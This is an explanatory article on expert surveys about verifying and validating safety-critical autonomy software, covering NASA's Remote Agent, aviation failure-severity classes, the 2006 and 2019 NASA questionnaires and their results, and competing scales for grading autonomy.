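# Expert surveys on the verification and validation of safety-critical autonomous software

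## Autonomy software, its verification and validation, and why experts are asked

Autonomy software chooses a system's actions towards a goal with little or no human control. Spacecraft, drones and driverless cars use it. In many of these systems, a software failure can injure or kill people, so the software is safety-critical. Before such a system goes into service, someone has to show that the software works, which engineers find much harder for autonomy software than for conventional control programs. Since the early 2000s, researchers have therefore asked the people who build and check autonomy software what it does, how they test it, what makes the testing hard and, sometimes, how likely it is to fail. How much researchers can learn about the risks from the answers depends on the kind of software and on how they ask the questions.

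### One example: Remote Agent

In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) describe an autonomous system as one that works out for itself how to achieve the goals people give it. They count an assembly-plant robot as automated rather than autonomous, even if it runs all day without an operator, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do. Ebert and Weyrich (2019) draw the line in much the same place, describing an automated system as one that carries out a fixed sequence of steps and cannot change it. Autonomous software need not be especially clever, and NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) warns that autonomy is not the same as artificial intelligence. Experts disagree about where autonomy begins and how to grade it, but Remote Agent, a spacecraft controller, is a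 clear case.

NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built Remote Agent to run a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. In May 1999 it took control of the probe Deep Space One and became the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft, according to Pecheur (2000) in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*. They built it because of distance and money. A signal from Earth can take 20 minutes to reach Mars, and none gets through while a spacecraft is behind a planet. Traditional planetary missions also needed ground crews of 100 to 300 people, as Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) point out in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, which describes a design for Remote Agent with three main parts.

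The planner works from a list of goals for the whole mission, which engineers load at launch. A small module called the mission manager picks the goals for the next period, typically two weeks, and combines them with the spacecraft's expected condition. The planner then searches for a schedule that satisfies a set of written constraints. To photograph an asteroid, for instance, the camera must be ready, the spacecraft must hold one orientation throughout the exposure, enough electric power must be available, and the main engine must be off because it shakes the spacecraft. The plan leaves some details open, such as exact start times.

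The executive carries out the plan by breaking each activity into commands for the lower-level flight software, which runs the thrusters and instruments. When one way of doing a task fails, the executive tries another or sends a recovery request to the diagnosis part. If it can neither carry out the plan nor repair it, it drops the plan, puts the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requests a new plan that starts from that state.

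The diagnosis part, Livingstone, has a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it is broken. It compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings and infers the most likely state of the hardware. Sensors are often less reliable than the equipment they monitor, so an odd reading may mean a broken valve or a broken sensor. When it receives a recovery request, Livingstone uses the same model to find the least demanding sequence of commands that restores the lost function.

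If the camera does not switch on, Livingstone infers the fault and the executive requests a recovery. If the recovery fails, the planner produces a new schedule for a spacecraft without a working camera. Programmers did not write that sequence in advance, and Muscettola and colleagues argue that they could not have written all such sequences, because several things can fail at once during a critical phase and there are soon too many combinations to list. Conventional flight software simplifies the problem, for example by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time, and leaves the rest to people on the ground. Remote Agent had to work out its response on board, so its testers could not read through a list of responses and approve each one.

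### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks that software meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it does what its users and surroundings need. Pecheur describes the distinction as whether software "does things right" or "does the right things". For example, an engineer verifies the planner by checking that no plan ever breaks the rule that the main engine stays off during an exposure. Validation includes asking whether the rules cover everything that could spoil a photograph, and whether Livingstone's model of a valve behaves like the real valve.

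The boundary between verification and validation depends on what counts as a requirement. Pecheur assigns every check a machine can perform to verification and reserves validation for human review of what people intended. By this definition, expert judgement is part of validation even when no one conducts a survey.

Certification is a legal step, which Nelson (2003), in *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software*, defines as recognition by an authority that a software product complies with the requirements. To get it, developers usually assemble a safety case, a file that records the hazards they found, what they did about each, their test results and the competence of their staff. Nelson cites Deep Space One as an example of a mission that depends on mission-critical software. It carried no crew, so a failure could ruin the mission but not kill anyone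 aboard. The same planner in an airliner would have had to go through the much stricter process of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States. This difference matters for the surveys because many respondents work on spacecraft, and working on an uncrewed probe does not give them experience with software whose failure can kill passengers.

The aviation software standard DO-178C sorts failures into five classes by how bad their effects would be, and researchers have used these classes in questionnaires. The definitions and probabilities below follow the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The letters are the software levels Nelson lists from DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard.

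| Class | What the failure would do | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | At most inconvenience for passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, a crew that works less efficiently, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
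| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

The probabilities apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, of which software is one part. The FAA treats them as guidelines and says that numerical tools complement engineering and operational judgement but do not replace it. No manufacturer can demonstrate the last figure by flying, because a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Manufacturers have to use the design, the failure rates of parts and analysis to argue that they meet that figure.

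### Why nobody can test every situation

Testers usually verify software by running it through scenarios. They supply inputs, compare the outputs with the expected ones and note any differences. With autonomy software, the number of scenarios quickly becomes unmanageable.

Imagine a controller whose correct action depends on 20 conditions, such as the battery charge, the position of a valve and the direction of the Sun. Each condition can take 5 values independently of the others. The number of situations is

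5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625,

or about 95 trillion. A test rig that got through a thousand of them every second would need roughly 3,000 years. One more condition with 5 values would make it 15,000. If the right action also depends on the situation just before, the rig has to cover pairs of situations, and there are 5⁴⁰ of those, about 9 followed by 27 zeros. Real tests are also much slower than a thousand a second, since the whole program has to run and the tester has to reset everything before the next one.

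The figure of 95 trillion situations overstates the problem in one respect, because many of them are equivalent for the software and a good tester can pick a few cases to represent many. But testers must decide which situations are equivalent, and this is hard to tell when a planner builds a new schedule each time. Even a passed test is limited evidence, because parts of an autonomous controller run concurrently, and Pecheur notes that small differences in their timing can make the same inputs produce different behaviour. Remote Agent had to be stopped in flight because of a timing fault that a year of testing had not triggered.

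Formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving properties of it, partly avoid this problem. One of them, model checking, searches all the states that a simplified model of the software can reach and looks for any that break a rule. Pecheur reports that a model checker processed a Livingstone model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars in under a minute, although the model had far more states than the 95 trillion above. The check was easier because every state lay within three steps of the start. The result applies only to the model, so somebody still has to judge whether the model matches the plant. Pecheur also warns that a correct model and a sound reasoning program do not guarantee a correct diagnosis, for instance when the sensors supply too little information.

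Autonomous software is even harder to verify and validate when engineers cannot inspect it. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, warns that "black box" software and AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

### Why researchers turn to experts

Failures that are rare enough to be acceptable are also too rare to supply good statistics early on, when the decision to deploy has to be made. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Confirming that rate by putting the car into service and counting accidents would mean running unverified cars among the public for a long time.

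Companies seldom publish their code, test results or lists of faults, so much of the existing evidence is private. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues give this as a reason for their 2019 questionnaire for practitioners and researchers in several industries.

Standards for autonomous systems also came late. In 2019 developers had DO-178C and its automotive counterpart ISO 26262, which cover complex safety-critical systems with some automation. Guidelines for autonomous systems appeared several years later, according to Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues. When a standard prescribes certain tests, an outsider can assume that certified projects ran them. Without such a standard, the simplest way to learn what a team did is to ask. AIAA (2025), the American professional society for aerospace engineers, still lists safety assurance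 for autonomous aerospace systems among the field's shortcomings.

Established methods also use experts. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. Ebert and Weyrich consider both methods' heavy dependence on human knowledge a weakness, since an analyst cannot list a failure that no one has thought of.

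Confidentiality and the rarity of some failures still limit what can be learned by asking experts. An engineer under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to answer a questionnaire, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suspect that this kept car makers' staff from answering theirs. Because some failures are so rare, a specialist may also have strong views on a kind of accident that he or she has never seen.

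### Four ways of asking

In a questionnaire, many people answer the same written questions. The 2019 questionnaire had 122 questions, some multiple-choice and some open-ended, and respondents skipped whole parts that did not apply to their work. The answers are easy to count, but the researcher cannot ask respondents what they meant by a word such as "autonomous".

Most interviews in this field are semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer prepares questions but can also follow up on the answers. Focus groups work the same way with several people at once, who also react to each other. These studies have few participants. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues summarise work on testing by Song and colleagues, who held focus group discussions with eight participants and interviewed five. Studies of this size can reveal a problem that no questionnaire writer had thought of, but they cannot show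 how common it is.

A workshop brings specialists together to work on a problem and often produces an agreed text. The paper by Leahy and colleagues similarly records the consensus of a working group from industry, universities and government. Such a text contains what the members were willing to accept, so a reader cannot tell how many doubted a given sentence.

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgements with stated uncertainty. An expert might give a best estimate of a failure rate and a range that should contain the true rate nine times out of ten. Unlike the other three methods, structured elicitation has a built-in check, because the organisers can include questions whose answers they know and see how often the expert's ranges contain those answers.

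Whatever the method, researchers cannot choose experts at random, because nobody keeps a register of the world's autonomy engineers. They usually take a convenience sample of people they can reach, and often enlarge it by snowball sampling, in which the first recipients pass the invitation on to colleagues. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues did both. They wrote to their own contacts, to mailing lists and to more than 300 people who had published papers on autonomy, and they advertised at conferences and in online forums. Engineers who published and went to conferences were much more likely to hear of the questionnaire than those who did neither. A percentage from such a sample describes only the people who answered, and the usual margin of error does not apply because it assumes random selection.

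### Three kinds of answer

The same expert can give answers of very different worth, depending on the question.

Some survey questions are about what a project did, such as which programming language it used or whether the system went through certification. In the 2019 questionnaire, respondents reported that 35 percent of the autonomous components they described used rule-based methods. An autonomous component is a part, such as a planner, that gives a larger system an autonomous capability. A respondent may misremember or misread the question, but someone with access to the project's files could look up the right answer.

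Other questions ask respondents to judge what is difficult. Respondents rated the complexity of the system as a moderate or major difficulty for 67 percent of components. Such a rating cannot be checked against a file, because it depends on what the engineer has worked on before and on what he or she calls "moderate". It is still good evidence of where engineers feel they struggle, which is useful to anyone deciding what tools to build. But a difficulty that engineers notice and work on may cause fewer accidents than one they overlook.

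Finally, an estimate of how likely failure is is a claim about the system's future behaviour, so experience can in principle prove it wrong. For a catastrophic failure, getting enough experience would take far too long, which is also why people want the estimate.

In 2019, 45 percent of respondents to the question put their application in the catastrophic or hazardous severity class. These classes describe what a failure would do if it happened, not how often failures would happen.

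## The NASA questionnaires of 2006 and 2019

In the mid-2000s, two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center surveyed their colleagues about autonomy software, mainly to learn how checking it compared with checking traditional safety-critical software. Engineers at the agency already disagreed about this. One of the two researchers, Johann Schumann, later helped write the 2019 questionnaire, which asked people in many industries what they had built and how they had tested it.

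### Is autonomy software harder to verify?

Testers of conventional flight software can try to exercise every path through the program. Shortly before Remote Agent flew, Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) argued in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* that this was impossible for software that must respond sensibly in an immense number of situations. They combined scenario tests with separate checks of the models the software reasons from. They still had to choose scenarios that covered enough of the possible situations, specify what the software should do in each, and build tools to compare its behaviour with those expectations. They also had few realistic test rigs, a problem conventional projects share. Despite these difficulties, they expected their approach to work on missions with much more autonomy.

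Erann Gat of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory thought engineers overestimated the difficulty of verifying and validating autonomy software. In *Autonomy software verification and validation might not be as hard as it seems*, Gat (2004) accepted that the problem was partly unsolved but pointed out that any nontrivial program has far more states than anyone can test. Spacecraft engineers had long handled this by grouping states in which the software behaves in qualitatively the same way, called equivalence classes, and testing a few states from each. Gat saw no reason why this should not work for autonomy software.

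Testing one situation per class can greatly reduce the number of tests. The imaginary controller with 20 conditions of 5 values each has about 95 trillion possible situations. If its software only checks whether each condition is above or below some threshold, those situations fall into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 classes, which a rig running one test a minute would get through in about two years. If only ten of the conditions affect a particular decision, that decision has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, which take 17 hours to test.

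This assumes that testers can put the boundaries between classes in the right places, that behaviour within a class is uniform, so that one correct response is good evidence for the others, and that there are few enough classes to test. In conventional software, a programmer has often written the threshold into the code, where a tester can find it. A planner's code instead contains constraints and a search procedure. The point at which it switches to a quite different schedule depends on how the constraints combine and isn't written in any line of code.

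In *Testing autonomous systems for deep space exploration*, Gat's laboratory colleagues Reinholtz and Patel (2008) later described what can go wrong at such points. They write that a small change in the input to a planning or scheduling algorithm usually produces a small change in the output, so if two responses are correct, a tester can reasonably conclude that the responses between them are probably correct too. But in some regions, which they call transition zones, a small change in the input produces a radically different output. For example, a planner might need a battery charge of 40 percent to schedule both a photograph and a radio session. At 41 percent it would schedule both, but at 39 percent it might drop the photograph, turn the spacecraft to charge its battery and move everything else in the schedule.

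Reinholtz and Patel expected autonomous systems to fail in these zones for two reasons. The software there runs at the limits of its conditions, where programmers often make mistakes. The resulting plan is also likely to be unusual, and it can push the rest of the spacecraft's software, which takes the plan as input, outside the range of normal use.

This does not refute Gat, because a transition zone is a boundary between classes, and he could reply that a careful tester tests boundaries in any program. That reply works only if testers can find the zones, which is much harder when a search determines the boundaries.

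### What is known of the 2006 survey

*Autonomy Software* (Schumann and Visser, 2006) reports a survey of researchers and scientists at NASA. It was presented at the IEEE Aerospace Conference, where Gat had made his case two years earlier. The survey asked what autonomy software is, what makes it hard to design and develop and, above all, how its verification and validation differ from those of traditional safety-critical software. Schumann and Visser were thinking mainly of drones, which can kill people if faulty software makes them crash in a densely populated area.

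NASA's public record of the six-page paper contains only an abstract. It mentions a broad range of notions of what autonomy software is, so the respondents apparently did not share a definition. It attributes the special difficulty of verification to the software's size, complex architecture and specialised algorithms, such as planners and constraint solvers (which search for values that satisfy a set of conditions). This is the reason given for the survey, not one of its results. The abstract also mentions a discussion of advanced verification tools that could reduce the risks, but does not name any. It does not include the number of respondents, the wording of the questions or any percentages.

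Later authors cite the paper for more specific points. *Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Helle, Schamai and Strobel, 2016), a review by engineers at Airbus, cites it for three familiar reasons why such systems are hard to test. The possible inputs and surroundings are too numerous and partly unknown at design time, the program logic is complex, and the system may react differently to the same input at different times. The review cites several other works for each reason and does not distinguish the views of Schumann and Visser's respondents from the two researchers' own conclusions.

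Even full survey results could not have settled the dispute with Gat. He agreed that most people considered the problem severe but argued that they were wrong, so a large majority at NASA calling it severe would not have refuted him. Testing his claim would require dividing a real planner's states into classes, running the tests and counting the faults they missed. The survey could still have shown which differences from traditional software the respondents had in mind and whether equivalence classes can deal with them. The respondents' jobs would also matter, because researchers who develop verification tools have some reason to find the problem hard, and those who build planners have some reason to find it manageable.

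### How the 2019 questionnaire worked

Schumann also co-wrote a 2016 NASA survey on model-based software engineering, in which engineers build a model of what the software should do, often in a graphical tool such as Simulink, and a code generator turns the model into code. The survey had 114 respondents from various industries around the world. It covered the benefits and difficulties of the method and how its users checked both the models and the generated code.

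The 2019 survey kept that subject and added autonomy and reuse, meaning the use of code, models or data from earlier projects. NASA's Software Assurance Research Program funded the work. Goseva-Popstojanova's team piloted a first version with colleagues and contacts who had practical experience with autonomous systems, then revised it in response to their comments. The final version was anonymous and ran online from 25 April to 20 June 2019. The results were not published until 2025.

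The questionnaire had 48 questions in six sections: the project and the respondent's role, the autonomous components, reuse, processes and standards, verification and validation, and bugs. Another version of the paper gives the number of questions as 122, possibly because the website repeated the components section for each component a respondent described.

Respondents first said whether they had worked on autonomous systems, and then whether they had used model-based software engineering. Anyone who answered no to both went straight to the end. Of the 129 people who started, 110 got past this point. They then answered questions about their project and gave the number of autonomous components they had worked on, from 0 to 10. Those who entered 0 skipped the section on components, and those whose projects had reused nothing skipped the section on reuse. The remaining three sections were open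 to everyone.

Under this routing, an engineer who had used model-based methods on a conventional autopilot but had never worked on autonomy software counted among the 110, so the early results describe a mixture of projects. Most of the evidence about autonomy itself comes from the only 38 people who described any autonomous components. They described 58 components in all. Those who described several count for more in these results than the 28 who described one, and two respondents described eight each.

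Respondents did not have to answer every question, and fewer answered the later ones. The question about industry had 99 respondents, the one about the severity of failure had 97, and the questions on certification, verification and bugs had between 32 and 41. The authors think some people gave up before the later sections. The people who answered the verification questions may therefore have been more patient or more interested than those who did not.

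Forty percent of the respondents who named an industry worked in the space industry, 16 percent in aviation, 13 percent in the military and 9 percent in the car industry. Car makers' staff made up 33 percent of respondents in 2016, when the survey did not ask about autonomy. Only 34 people gave their role in the project, and they could choose several. The most common roles were design (21) and research (17), while about a dozen people chose testing and quality assurance. None of the 34 developed or sold tools.

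Of 97 respondents, 45 percent rated the severity of a failure as catastrophic or hazardous, 39 percent as major, and 8 percent as minor, while 8 percent did not know. The combined share for catastrophic and hazardous was close to the 46 percent in the 2016 survey, which used a slightly different scale. Respondents classified the severity themselves, so an engineer on an uncrewed probe might call the loss of the mission catastrophic even though nobody would die.

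### Which algorithms the components used

The questionnaire recorded what kind of algorithm each of the 58 components used. *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse* (Schumann and He, 2020), a NASA report on gaps in the checking of autonomy software, explains why each kind is hard to verify. The table combines the shares from the survey with the report's explanations.

| Algorithm | Share of components, 2019 | How it works | Difficulty for verification |
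|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 35% | Follows rules that developers wrote in advance | An expert can read each rule, but there may be too many to check that they are correct and consistent |
| Planning | 22% | Carries out a sequence of actions, or builds one | Building a plan on board requires a search, which usually has no fixed time limit |
| Statistical and filtering methods | 18% | Estimates the state of the system from noisy sensor data | Engineers understand the common filters well, but some others use random numbers |
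| Machine learning, offline | 9% | Learns from data during development, then stays fixed | The code is simple, but what the component "knows" is in its learned parameters |
| Machine learning, online | 3% | Continues to learn in service | It may have no fixed limit on time or memory, and what it does can depend on everything that went before |

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues were surprised that machine learning accounted for only 12 percent, given how much media attention it was getting. Other answers fit the low figure. Of 69 respondents, 66 percent ran their autonomous code without special hardware, and 70 percent did no computing in the cloud or on a remote server. Training a neural network often requires such equipment. This agreement makes it less likely that respondents misread the question about algorithms. However, the figure comes from mid-2019 and a sample with few people from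 the car industry, so it is no guide to how much autonomy software uses machine learning today.

The account by Schumann and He also shows where equivalence classes do not help. Safety-critical software usually has to meet strict deadlines. A component that runs 80 times a second must finish each run within 12.5 milliseconds, and engineers normally prove this by working out its longest possible running time. They often cannot do this for a search, because it continues until it finds something. Two states may lead to the same correct plan and so belong to the same class, yet the planner may find that plan in time from one state and too late from the other.

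Non-determinism undermines the argument more directly. If an algorithm draws random numbers or runs as several parallel processes, one correct response is weak evidence that it will respond correctly in the same state again, and even weaker evidence about other states in the same class. If an algorithm takes its whole history into account, the tester would have to sort histories into classes instead of states, and there are vastly more histories than states. These problems affect some algorithms much more than others, and Gat's argument holds up best for simple rule-based components, the most common type in the survey.

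### What respondents found difficult

Respondents rated six difficulties for 50 of the components. System complexity was a moderate or major difficulty for 67 percent, an uncertain environment for 57 percent, achieving the desired level of autonomy for 40 percent, non-deterministic algorithms for 23 percent, people's lack of trust in the system for 15 percent, and the interaction between people and the computer for 9 percent.

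The two highest ratings match the first two reasons in the Airbus review. The third reason, unpredictable reactions to the same input, has a much lower rating, probably because most of the components did not learn, and a program that follows fixed rules usually does the same thing each time. The rating might be quite different in a sample with more neural networks and online learning.

The low rating for lack of trust is little evidence of whether users trust these systems, because the questionnaire was aimed at software practitioners and researchers, not at pilots, ground controllers or passengers. Developers may hear about users' doubts only late in a project, or never.

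The six difficulties that respondents rated did not include verification, so the ratings do not show whether respondents found it harder than, say, coping with an uncertain environment. In the section on reuse, 34 percent of the 29 respondents called the verification and validation of reused software a moderate or major difficulty. That is noticeably lower than the ratings for complexity and environment, but the question concerned a narrower task and fewer people answered it.

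The answers about requirements do more to explain why verification is hard, since vague requirements leave little to check the software against. For the 51 components covered by this question, developers wrote requirements in ordinary language more than twice as often as in some formal notation. The requirements were as detailed as those for the rest of the system for 63 percent of components, and more detailed for about a quarter. Schumann and He give the example of a requirement that the battery voltage must stay above 10 volts "in all unforeseen circumstances", which is hard to test because no tester can list those circumstances. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues recommend that projects define early on the conditions in which the system has to work, which would at least give testers specific conditions to try.

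### How teams checked the software

Thirty-six people answered a question about which properties their projects had verified and validated. Of these, 83 percent named performance, 78 percent correctness, 61 percent robustness, 56 percent safety and 11 percent (four people) security.

The figure for safety is a good reason to look into particular projects, since 84 percent of respondents had said that a failure would be major or worse. But it does not show that four in ten dangerous systems went without a safety check. Many of the 97 people who rated severity did not answer the later question, and the published results do not show how those with the most dangerous applications answered it. A separate safety team may also have done work that the respondent did not count.

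A more direct question was whether the project had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions. Of 32 respondents, 56 percent said yes and 22 percent said no. The rest chose "not applicable", many of them presumably because their system had no such functions.

The reported methods were mostly conventional. For autonomous components, simulation-based testing accounted for 20 percent, unit and integration testing (checking parts alone and then together) for 19 percent, and manual reviews of models or code for 18 percent. Automated analysis of models, which includes model checking, accounted for 3 percent. Its share rose to 10 percent for checking the models themselves, but testing, simulation and manual review were still more common. Only 24 percent of 33 respondents had used any tool to check their models. The tools they named included the model checkers UPPAAL and PRISM.

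Schumann and Visser presented advanced tools as a way to reduce the risks of autonomy software, but 13 years later few respondents used such tools. Recruitment is unlikely to explain this, because the authors' contacts and the published researchers they invited probably knew more about formal methods than the average engineer. The survey did not ask why people avoided the tools. Respondents may have found them too hard to use, unable to handle their software, or unnecessary.

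Many systems also check themselves while they run, and 34 people answered questions about this. The most common method, at 29 percent, was checking that variables such as temperature or speed stay within their permitted ranges. Monitoring whether the system still meets its requirements was at 21 percent. Checking that a command has had its intended effect, for example that a valve is open after the software has commanded it to open, was at 16 percent.

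When a monitor found an error, the most common response was to notify a human operator (30 percent of answers), followed by handing control to the operator (20 percent) and acting autonomously (16 percent). Adapting the mission autonomously and treating the error like any other system failure each accounted for 14 percent, and taking control away from the operator for 3 percent. About half the answers therefore relied on a person, even though respondents described most of their components as fully autonomous in normal operation. That person may not be available in time if, for example, a spacecraft is behind a planet or a car's passenger is asleep.

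The paper presents the figures for methods and responses as percentages of respondents, but they are more likely percentages of all the ticks, because people could tick several options and the six responses to an error add up to 97 percent. If so, the share of teams using each method was higher than the figure given. The algorithm shares may also be percentages of ticks. The order of the options would be the same either way.

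### Certification and bugs

Of 41 respondents, 24 percent said their system had gone through certification, and 26 percent said autonomous components were part of a certified system. The authors suggest that developers may have had no suitable standard for certifying such components in 2019. That is plausible, but many of these projects, such as uncrewed probes and research prototypes, may not have needed certification.

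Respondents also used the word "certification" broadly. When asked which standards they had followed, those whose systems had gone through certification named NASA standards, internal company standards, and the Security Technical Implementation Guide, which covers secure computer settings. Meeting an internal standard is not the same as approval by an outside authority, so the share of systems that had passed anything like aviation certification may have been well below 24 percent.

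About a quarter of 40 respondents said their projects followed no coding standard (a set of rules for avoiding common programming mistakes). Of 39 respondents, 38 percent used agile development, in which a team builds software in short cycles and revises its aims as it goes, and 19 percent used the traditional waterfall method, in which one stage follows another.

The last section asked whether the project had found bugs specific to autonomous functions, to the model-based approach or to reuse. Nine of the 32 respondents (28 percent) reported bugs specific to autonomy, 47 percent said they had found none, and 25 percent chose "not applicable". Some gave causes, such as failures of components the team had bought ready-made and overfitting, in which a learned component fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

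The 28 percent is not a failure rate, because a yes to this question can mean one trivial bug or fifty dangerous ones. Respondents could answer no because the software was sound or because nobody had looked hard enough. Some projects had not specifically tested their autonomous functions, so a few of the negative answers may come from teams that had little chance of finding such bugs.

The answers on reuse are more useful because they show a problem that teams can fix. Eight respondents (25 percent) had found bugs caused by reuse. The causes included conflicting versions, incompatible parts, side effects of adapting old code and errors left from an earlier release. Yet only 19 percent of 33 respondents had specifically verified and validated what they reused, and 56 percent had not. Of the 30 respondents who rated the effect of reuse on quality, 40 percent thought quality had improved and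 23 percent thought it had fallen.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues conclude from the survey that industry has successfully developed safety-critical systems with a substantial degree of autonomy. The survey shows that people were building such systems, but the published results contain nothing about accidents or failures in service, so they cannot show whether the systems were successful. The researchers also take the use of model-based software engineering by more than a third of respondents as a strong sign that it is useful. But they had invited people partly for their experience with it, so a fairly high share was to be expected.

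### The repeat survey

The 2019 survey is the first part of a study that the authors planned to continue. In 2025 they were working on a repeat to find out how practice has changed and whether engineers still face the same difficulties and use as little machine learning. No results from the repeat seem to be public yet.

A second set of answers would be especially useful for machine learning, where the 2019 figures have probably aged most. Comparing the two sets will take care, because if many more car engineers answer this time, the share of machine learning could rise even if nobody in the space industry has changed how they work. Keeping the wording of the questions and comparing each industry with its own 2019 answers could reduce this problem, but only 9 percent of the 2019 respondents were from the car industry, so there is little to compare its new answers with.

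## How experts define and grade autonomy

The NASA researchers surveyed in 2006 had many different notions of what autonomy software is, which makes their answers hard to combine. To deal with this problem, some survey designers ask a closed question, in which respondents choose the level that fits their system from a scale. Others ask an open question and let respondents explain what autonomy means. Closed answers are easy to count, but respondents have to adopt the designers' idea of autonomy, which varies a great deal from scale to scale. Open answers show where experts disagree, but rarely how many experts are on each side.

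### What NASA and AIAA mean by autonomy

NASA defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while "operating independently of external control". It distinguishes autonomy from automation, on which autonomy often relies. For example, a heater that switches on below a set temperature is automation, and a planner can depend on it while deciding what the spacecraft does next. Artificial intelligence is a set of methods that an autonomous system may or may not use. NASA also states that the main purpose of autonomy technology is not to make a system adaptive, intelligent or "smart".

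In *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, a chapter of *Frontiers of Engineering* (2011), Frost calls the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, marginally autonomous but "certainly not intelligent". It can vacuum a room without knowing the size and layout beforehand, and it can tell when its brushes need cleaning, but there are many situations it cannot handle alone.

The word "external" in NASA's definition does not cover a ship's crew, because NASA counts people and procedures as parts of a system and says that an autonomous system may combine humans and machines. Astronauts who fly a ship around Mars by hand, without help from Earth, therefore form an autonomous system with their ship. The same ship would get the lowest grade on a scale that measures how much the computer decides.

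AIAA's task force on autonomy doubts that anyone can discuss autonomy without arguing about its definition. Its *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (June 2025) defines an autonomous system as an air or space system that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" while working independently or with limited outside control. This definition is looser than NASA's in that it includes a drone whose operator occasionally corrects its route, but stricter in that someone must have given the system its authority and set limits on it.

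AIAA also separates autonomy from decision aids, which recommend an action and leave a person or another system to take it. Its example is the collision avoidance system that warns airline pilots of nearby traffic and may advise them to climb or descend. But AIAA counts conventional fault protection as autonomy, even though the software only detects faults that engineers predicted and responds with actions they chose in advance. Ebert and Weyrich call a system automated if it carries out a fixed sequence of steps, so they would probably classify much of this software as automated rather than autonomous.

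### The scales

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues trace the idea of autonomy levels to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines. His ten-level scale measures how much control the human has. At level 1, a person makes every decision. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts first and then must report what it did. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

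In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. A fault monitor that reads the sensors and infers what has broken, but leaves the response to people, has a high level for the first two functions and a low level for the last two, a difference that a single overall level would not show.

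The best-known scale is J3016, which the engineering society SAE publishes for road vehicles. It runs from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy in any driving environment). A level 1 car has at least one autonomous feature, such as cruise control. A level 2 car combines features to steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3 a driver must be ready to take over, while a level 4 car needs no such driver within the conditions its makers have specified. The levels mainly describe what the driver still has to do, so Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues put Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" at level 2, despite its name.

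LaVallee, Jacobsohn, Olsen and Reilly wrote six levels for a survey of the space industry that they published in 2006, the same year as Schumann and Visser's survey at NASA. They are:

1. manual
2. automatic notification
3. intelligent reasoning on the ground with human control
4. intelligent reasoning on the ground with autonomous control
5. intelligent reasoning on board
6. autonomous thinking spacecraft

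The 2019 questionnaire combined the four functions with a shorter scale because no existing framework suited every industry. For each autonomous component, respondents chose a level for acquiring, analysing, deciding and acting. At level 1 the human is primary and the computer only assists. At level 2 the computer operates with human interaction, at level 3 it operates independently of a human whose capabilities are limited, and at level 4 it has full autonomy.

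Other scales apply only to spacecraft. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* proposes levels from 0 to 10, adapted from a framework for uncrewed vehicles that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supports. Each level describes how the system observes, orients itself, decides and acts. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) presents six levels, modelled on the scales for cars and aircraft, and proposes extending them to swarms of spacecraft and to ground stations. Its scale is meant partly to introduce autonomy in phases so that users come to accept it, a different purpose from describing existing systems in a survey.

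### One fault on six scales

Suppose a spacecraft's camera does not switch on while a planet blocks the radio link to Earth. A spacecraft that follows a script detects that the camera has not responded, enters a safe standby state and waits for instructions. One that works like Remote Agent infers that the camera is broken, makes a new schedule without photographs, continues the mission and reports to Earth when the link returns.

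The table grades how each spacecraft handles the fault. The grades are interpretations of the scales' wording, because the scales' designers did not grade these two cases. Another reader might set some grades a level higher or lower.

| Scale | Spacecraft that follows a script | Spacecraft that diagnoses and replans |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan, 1 to 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Parasuraman and others, 1 to 10 for each function | High, except for analysing | High for all four functions |
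| SAE J3016, 0 to 5 (by analogy with a car) | 4 | 4 |
| LaVallee and others, 1 to 6 | No level clearly fits | 5 |
| 2019 questionnaire, 1 to 4 for each function | 3 or 4, except for analysing | 3 or 4 for all four functions |
| Bajwa, 0 to 10 | 3 | 4 |

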